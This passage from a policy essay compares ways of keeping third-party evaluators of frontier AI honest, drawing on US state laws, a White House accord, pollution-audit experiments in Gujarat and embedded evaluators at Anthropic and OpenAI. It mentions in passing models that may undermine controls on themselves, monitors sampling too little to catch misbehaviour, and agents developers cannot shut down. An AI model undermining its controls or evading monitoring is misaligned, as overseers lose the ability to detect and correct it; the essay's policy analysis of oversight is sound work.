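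### California and New York State

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, instead requires large developers to describe what they do.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, and it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. The easiest way to comply is to write that the company consults outside experts where appropriate, consult none, and truthfully report that.

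That answer would at least be public and clear. Journalists could compare it with other developers' answers, and readers could tell whether an evaluation existed. A missing report would also be a violation in itself, which it was not under Local Law 144.

But SB 53 also encourages developers to make vague promises. A developer has to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises 20 business days of outside testing for every model breaks the law if it allows only ten, but one that promises to seek outside views "as appropriate" can allow none, so lawyers will prefer the second wording. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a few minimum requirements for what every framework must contain, so that a company would no longer take on more legal risk than its rivals by making a more precise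 promise.

New York State's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. But the Act doesn't require an independent audit either, so a developer can probably meet most of its duties with the documents it wrote for California. The new office may eventually matter more than the documents, because financial regulators are used to asking companies to prove their written claims.

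### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The accord is about a page long and sets out four layers of control:

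- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the words that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes.
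- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light regulatory approach. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text allows that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law.

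On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January.

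A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor hadn't started work. The announcement set no minimum for the auditor's access, staff or time. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with outside evaluators, so they may not have to do anything new. The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies must choose their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine.

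The phrase "operating as intended" leaves an even larger gap, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a monitoring system to review 5% of its agents' work, and it reliably does so. An auditor could truthfully report that the system operates as intended, even if it would miss most serious misbehaviour. EY had the same problem when it checked Facebook against Facebook's own definitions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so it has no shared test that would expose a weak design. The signatories promised only to meet regularly and develop standards.

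The fourth layer could be more useful than the third. In their September open letter, the evaluators asked for unfiltered access to company boards, and the accord commits each company to have a board committee receive its outside evaluators' reports. Directors who have read a warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the warning, so customers and legislators might learn of it only after an accident.

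### Does a promise mean more when someone is watching?

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised internal and external red-teaming of their models, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They intended the commitments to last until regulations replaced them. Yet outside testing before release was still rare in early 2024.

Evidence from polluting factories suggests when such promises are likely to hold. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and corrected them. Short and Toffel examined which sites improved after committing to this kind of self-policing.

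Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Sites that had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through, while sites with poor records were significantly less likely to. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's willingness to behave well but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

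The findings on surveillance and threats probably differ because a company facing an immediate penalty will promise whatever it takes to avoid it, then lose interest once the threat has passed. The effect of frequent inspection doesn't depend on the company's attitude when it made the promise, and inspection also reassures careful companies that careless rivals aren't getting ahead. But the study couldn't assign threats to factories at random, so those that volunteered without one may have been better run from the start, in ways the data didn't record.

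These results are only half encouraging for the AI accord. The companies signed without a formal threat of sanctions, but no regulator is responsible for checking whether they do what they promised. Factories under the Clean Air Act already had legal limits, permits and government inspectors when they promised to police themselves.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of how to combine persuasion with punishment. They argued that a regulator should begin by assuming good faith and using advice and persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves to a warning, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspending or revoking its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator relents. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

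They argued for starting gently partly because a conversation is cheaper than a prosecution. They also thought that if regulators treated willing companies as suspects, those companies would become unwilling and do only what the rule required. But persuasion works only if the company knows what penalties could follow. In their view, regulators can be gentler when they have a severe penalty available, and a regulator that has only the severe penalty will seldom dare to use it.

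Escalation also depends on the regulator noticing lapses. If it stops checking because companies seem to comply, they have a reason to stop complying, as in the inspection game.

The Commission's record under the DSA resembles the pyramid. By January 2026, according to KPMG, it had sent 58 requests for information, which had led to 15 investigations. Five of these had reached preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with the fine on X. The Commission has become tougher since then. By the end of August 2026, it had fined companies a total of €870 million under the DSA, including €550 million for AliExpress.

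Many auditors weaken this pyramid by no longer giving opinions once the Commission opens an investigation, which is when it has moved up a level because it suspects something serious. Investigations can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, fined it two years later, and was still investigating its risk management at that point. The Commission could close this gap by telling auditors that an open investigation does not justify withholding a conclusion, and by protecting them from liability if they reach an honest conclusion that it later rejects.

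Starting gently is harder to defend with AI. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator learns whom to trust by giving companies a chance to fail, which is reasonable when the first failure is a late report or a modest spill, but much less reasonable when it could be an agent that its developer can't shut down. A regulator could still be friendly about paperwork and honest mistakes while insisting from the first day on the information it needs to notice a serious problem. The White House accord is gentle about both mistakes and information, and the Commission has so far been able to choose how much information to ask for.

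## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

In almost every industry with outside audits, the audited company hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no exception. To test the effect of this arrangement, they worked with a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change it for half of a group of factories and keep it for the rest.

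### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

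The rules also included safeguards meant to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

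The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half had audits under new terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
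- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

These repeat measurements showed how inaccurate audits were under the usual system. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A reading just below the limit keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously good. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had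 reported, probably because inventing an ordinary reading was cheaper than measuring and documenting an excellent one.

Under the new terms, the share of reports in the narrow band dropped to 39%, compared with 14% in the repeat readings, so some false reporting continued. Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the reform reduced such reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting better auditors.

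Emissions were also 28% lower at the plants in the reformed system about six months after the last audits, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The way the board punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, it cut off the plant's utilities or threatened to close it in less than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Plants far above the limit cleaned up because they could expect serious punishment, which plants slightly above it had less reason to fear. Honest audits gave the board better information, but plants responded only as far as they expected the board to act on it.

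In January 2015 the board issued new statewide guidelines. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, these include random assignment, fixed or pooled fees and random checks of reports. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can choose who audits a plant. Duflo and colleagues had estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they stressed that both figures were tentative. They also warned that the effect could fade if the people doing the repeat measurements began colluding with the auditors.

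### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor, because every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms at once. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could pocket the extra money. If someone checked the readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And if the researchers assigned auditors at random but let the plant set the fee, it might not cover the cost of measurements.

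The bonuses may have made auditors report more accurately. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell gradually during 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of 2010, when the bonuses for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks alone also improved accuracy. Auditors working under the usual system became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their client plants, even though the plants were still paying them.

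Gujarat's experience is a warning about reforms that rely on licensing. Its auditors already needed certificates, had to leave a client after three years and risked losing their livelihood for a false report, yet fabrication was still widespread.

Repeat measurements would be harder to organise for AI. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of the same model, which would reveal invented or careless results. But a conclusion such as "the risk is very low" has no true value that a second team could measure, as it could with pollution. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching a second opinion on questions like these, they might learn to give the conventional answer. Paying for accuracy works better for narrow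 tests with clear scores.

### Random auditors, but not random inspections

A second experiment with the Gujarat board suggests that chance should not also decide what an auditor examines. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before.

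The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator planned. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator had poor information about pollution even so, and better monitoring would have helped it further.

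The two experiments' results are consistent because the people making the choice had different goals. A plant that knows which auditors are lenient will use that knowledge to avoid detection, while an inspector who knows which plants are dirty will use it to find violations. So a developer should have little or no say in who evaluates its AI, but the evaluator should have plenty of freedom during the evaluation. The Hugging Face investigators had much less freedom than Gujarat's inspectors, because their agreed scope kept them from following up signs of a broader pattern.

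Letting an evaluator choose which systems to examine also carries a risk, because an evaluator on friendly terms with a developer could keep choosing systems it already knows are safe. Adding a few random checks would make this easier to notice and would cover systems that nobody suspected.

### Factory audits and credit ratings

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all of them. The brand paid for some audits, and the supplier or an intermediary such as an agent paid for others.

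Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, according to Hugill, Short and Toffel's 2021 summary of the study. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

Who paid was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But Short and colleagues ruled out some obvious alternative explanations. They compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between good and bad factories can't explain the result. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence that decision. The suppliers also weren't hiring a more lenient company, because the same one did every audit, yet the source of the money somehow affected what its staff wrote down.

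Returning auditors may find fewer problems because factories fix them between visits. The study accounted for how many audits a factory had already had, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Short and colleagues had expected returning auditors to find fewer problems because auditors may grow friendly with the managers and tend to look again at whatever they found last time. A new team has different habits and notices different things.

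But experience and training helped auditors find violations, so a novice who replaces a veteran could miss more of them. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and embedded evaluators may spend months on this. Rotation would work best if the new evaluators were as skilled as the ones they replaced, but such people are hard to find in a field this small.

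Competition between auditors cannot replace a better way of choosing them. Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and under the common "issuer-pay" model, the borrower pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P long dominated the business, and regulators wanted more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival, the two older agencies' ratings rose but became worse at predicting default. The ratings also matched the bond market's estimates of risk less closely.

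*Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009), an earlier draft, suggested that rating agencies protected from new entrants had kept up quality partly to protect their reputations. That fits Klein and Leffler's model, because competition shrinks the future profits that make a reputation worth protecting. Competition also lets a borrower who is disappointed with one agency go to another. Fitch's growth may have coincided with other changes in the market, so it might not explain all of the decline in rating quality.

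Having more AI evaluators could make things worse if developers choose their own. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of being lenient enough to overlook a particular problem, and the developer knows which ones are. With two evaluators, there is a 36% chance that at least one is lenient. With eight, it is 83%. If somebody else picks the evaluator at random, the chance of getting a lenient one stays at 20% however many there are. A public body choosing among evaluators would benefit greatly from having more of them, but so would a developer looking for a lenient one.

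### How AI evaluators get their money

AI evaluators have four main sources of money: donors, the developers themselves, investors and governments. Each leaves some conflict of interest.

METR relies on donations instead of fees, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If METR fell out with one of these companies, it could lose access to that company's models. Donors can also have interests in the results. A donor might own shares in a developer, or might have given money because of a strong belief that AI is dangerous and be disappointed by reassuring results. METR's recent fundraising makes it less dependent on any single gift, but donations are an unreliable way to support a whole profession.

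When a developer pays its evaluator, it creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment examined. Anthropic acknowledged this conflict in September 2026, when it decided to pay directly for the Faculty staff working inside the company. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it did so because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Disclosing who pays is better than hiding it, but readers still can't tell whether the money affected a particular conclusion. Gujarat's regulator knew that the plants paid their auditors, and the reports were still unreliable.

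Consulting firms may have a further conflict of interest if they sell other services to the companies they evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that individual evaluators may have conflicts too. Someone who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't sell for some time, while someone who hopes to work there next may not want to write a harsh report.

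Investors are a newer source of funding for evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. An evaluator with investors doesn't need a contract from any particular developer to stay in business for the year, but its investors eventually expect revenue, and the leading developers may be among its best potential customers. Its incentives depend largely on who buys the results. An insurer or hospital deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know about its faults, while the developer selling the model may not.

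Public institutes don't need to please a client to pay their staff. But they answer to governments, which often want their own country's AI companies to succeed. A public institute can also lose access for reasons unrelated to safety or money, as the British one did in September.

Every kind of evaluator depends on the developer for access, and no rule about payment changes that. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence is about more than pay, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR's equivalent worry is whether the company will invite it back. Working for free doesn't remove that worry and may even weaken the evaluator's position slightly, since a developer that has paid for a year of work has a financial reason to let the evaluator finish.

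Non-participation was less of a problem in Gujarat, because the law required plants to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year. Under the usual system, especially dirty plants seem to have been among those that didn't file. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could currently decline to take part without breaking any audit law in the United States.

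### Pooled funds, public assignment and accreditation

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluators and pay them. Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, wants governments to license groups called independent verification organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Brundage and colleagues would keep a private market of auditors but put it under much stricter professional rules. The arrangements differ in who makes the important choices:

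| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat after the reform | A random draw | A central pool, or the plant at a fixed fee | Independent technical staff, at random |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | The fund's administrators |
| Licensed verifiers | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The licensing government |
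| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer, on standard terms | Not settled | A new oversight body |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of what it spends on equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI into a fund. In mid-2025 that would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the average audit fees of large American companies in the S&P 500. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum requirements for evaluators' experience and security, rotate evaluators who work with a single company, and give evaluators a protected way to report interference.

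The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with the next contract, which is a large improvement. But as described, it still depends on developers' willingness to pay. Suppose four companies contribute $50 million each. If the fund keeps appointing an evaluator that one of them detests, that company can threaten to leave, which would cut the budget by a quarter. The administrators would then face the pressure that individual evaluators face today. A commitment to contribute for several years would help, and a compulsory levy would help more. Contributors should also have to promise access to whichever evaluator the fund appoints, since neither measure would guarantee it.

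Licensing has more political support. In July 2026, two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent verification organisations. California has since passed two laws, one setting up a framework for these organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both laws. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff."

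Freedman is right about the danger, but a licence only partly addresses it. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the rest would have a licence to lose. But Fathom describes its proposal as a marketplace, and if developers can choose freely among licensed organisations, they can still favour the most lenient. The licensing body would have to check the evaluators' work regularly and be willing to withdraw licences. Gujarat's board had that power under the old system, and it didn't prevent the fabrication.

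A public body could go further and assign the evaluator itself. The United States took a small step towards this when its AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of today's federal testing centre, selected Scale AI to test models. Scale AI explained in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers could choose whether to use the tests and whether to share the results with the government, so a developer could keep a bad result private. The European Commission's power to send in its own experts comes closer to what the Gujarat board does, but only when the Commission chooses to use it.

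A government that assigns evaluators could also abuse that power for political ends, sending its toughest evaluator to a company that had criticised it and an easy one to a favoured supplier. Gujarat avoided this by taking the choice away from officials too. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of test and drawing from it at random.

Brundage and colleagues focus more on the conditions of an evaluator's appointment than on who makes it. They want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company but don't settle on one. An accreditation programme would certify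 auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could revoke accreditation.

The model for that last body is the American board that has overseen companies' financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It is an encouraging precedent for checking auditors' work, but less so for changing who hires them. Duflo and colleagues record that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported compulsory rotation of auditors when Congress was considering that law. Congress left it out, and companies still hire their own auditors.

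The proposal's four assurance levels address a different weakness by showing readers how much an auditor could check independently and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for leading AI systems. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which would require more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of its risk management.

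These labels would stop a developer from presenting a four-day test as a thorough audit, but they don't show whether the auditor was inclined to favor the developer. Such an auditor could still write a misleading report after being given deep access, and the high level on the label might make readers trust it more. Each report should also state who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether either could drop the auditor over an unwelcome result.

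None of the proposals is a complete answer, but they can be combined. A public body could draw the evaluator from an accredited list, a compulsory fund could pay it, and an oversight board could repeat some of the tests. Assurance levels would show readers how thorough the evaluation was. Gujarat's reform also combined several measures, and its designers thought each made the others more effective.

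### What if few evaluators are good enough?

Developers have a serious objection to having evaluators assigned by lottery. Testing an advanced model for help with biological weapons takes rare expertise, and perhaps only a handful of organisations can do it well. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field of evaluators is "not robust enough right now." A lottery could pick a team that spends a week learning what a more qualified one would already know. The developer knows its own systems and may know best who understands them. It also has to trust the evaluator with dangerous material.

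Some of the evidence supports this objection. In Gujarat, the auditors took fairly standard measurements, so one competent team could replace another. Duflo and colleagues accepted that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has to spend a lot of effort learning a client's business. Their later study found that informed choices about inspections were far more effective than random ones.

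But the regulator making those informed choices wanted to find polluters. A developer choosing its own evaluator may want a thorough, quick or lenient one, and outsiders can't tell which. The developer can still contribute useful knowledge without making the decision. For example, it could tell the appointing body what skills the job requires, and object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or poor security. The objections would need limits, because a developer that can reject two of three qualified evaluators without giving good reasons has effectively chosen the third.

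Even a shortlist of two or three would help, because the developer couldn't be sure of getting its favourite. Evaluators would also have less reason to please the developer, since doing so would no longer secure the next job. Where no single organisation has all the necessary skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several work together or subcontract some of the work. The appointing body could enlarge the field by pairing experienced evaluators with newer ones in such teams.

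When only one organisation can do the work, the evaluator can't be chosen by lot. A fund could still offer that organisation a three-year contract that no developer can end, and pay a university group to repeat a sample of its tests. The developer would have to give access for all three years, even after a bad report in the first year.

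## Does working inside the company make evaluators better informed or more lenient?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator uses the developer's offices, computers and internal tools, and sees much more than someone who tests a finished model from outside. American banks and nuclear plants have had close oversight of this kind for decades. Their experience suggests that access to a company's daily work reveals more, but evaluators can become too considerate of the people they meet there.

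### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. It plans three tiers, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

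- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can dispute in public.
- Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Only METR has reached the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, subject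 to limited redactions.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

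New evaluators start in a lower tier while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Limiting access at first makes sense for security, but it means SecureBio is judging a company that will soon decide whether to move it up a tier. Anthropic could reduce the pressure to be lenient by publishing its criteria for moving up and stating that an unfavourable report won't count against an evaluator.

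### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of its four assessors has a separate subject:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
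- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. A broader assessment of the monitoring system depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
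- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience.

Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check was the first task Dario Amodei gave embedded evaluators when he proposed them in September.

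OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. The other terms vary. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

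Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of an assessor's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. These terms would have prevented Transluce from publishing results about the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

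| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, with access that Amodei promised would be ongoing | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed subject for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague, outside the closed categories | Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI authorises |
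| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope, and some material within it |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their work |
| Delay or veto | No veto | OpenAI can request delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

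Anthropic's terms are considerably better for an evaluator who wants to follow unexpected evidence. The table makes them look somewhat better than they are, because it shows only the top tier, and SecureBio's terms are stricter in one respect than those of OpenAI's assessors. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI calls this a first phase. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

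### What insiders gain and what it may cost

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues for working inside the company because an embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to the people who made them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees also "tell you what you're missing." Von Arx said that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the messages employees send one another on the company's internal Slack.

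Evaluators who work inside the company depend every day on help from the employees whose work they assess. Calling a team careless is harder after three months of eating lunch with its members, especially if the evaluator still needs answers from them. Evaluators may also hope to work for the company one day, since developers are among the few employers that hire people with their skills.

The company can also watch evaluators more closely when they work inside it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave two outside researchers access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had company staff with them on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They couldn't independently disclose whether OpenAI had made redactions. A company that owns the evaluators'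 computers could in principle see which files they open and work out what they suspect before they ask anyone about it.

Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI supervise the assessors' contact with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But the company would know about the conversation before an employee could report anything awkward, and the October dismissals give that employee a reason to stay silent.

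Some leniency might be acceptable if insiders find enough additional problems. For example, if an outside evaluator finds and reports 20% of a developer's serious problems, an insider who finds 60% still tells the public about more of them, provided the insider reports over a third of what they find. But a lenient insider will probably leave out the most embarrassing problems, which may also be the most dangerous, and readers will take an insider's silence as better evidence of safety than an outsider's.

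METR's recent work shows that evaluators with deep access can still disagree with the company. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic let it publish, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI-automated research.

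However, that review began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had under the October terms. METR's work therefore shows that evaluators can learn a lot and still disagree with their host, but it can't show how a team will write after a year inside the company.

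### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. These banks know their own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators hope that examiners working inside will notice dangerous bets before the public has to pay for them. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

Research on banking supports the idea that closer supervision reduces risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district. A bank that is among the largest in its district therefore gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with larger banks. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and were less sensitive to downturns, but were no less profitable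 and grew no more slowly.

A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. In 1983 a regional supervisor of American savings banks moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff stayed behind. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that savings banks in the region then took more risks and that more of them failed. Both studies concern the amount of supervision, so they don't show whether examiners should work inside the bank.

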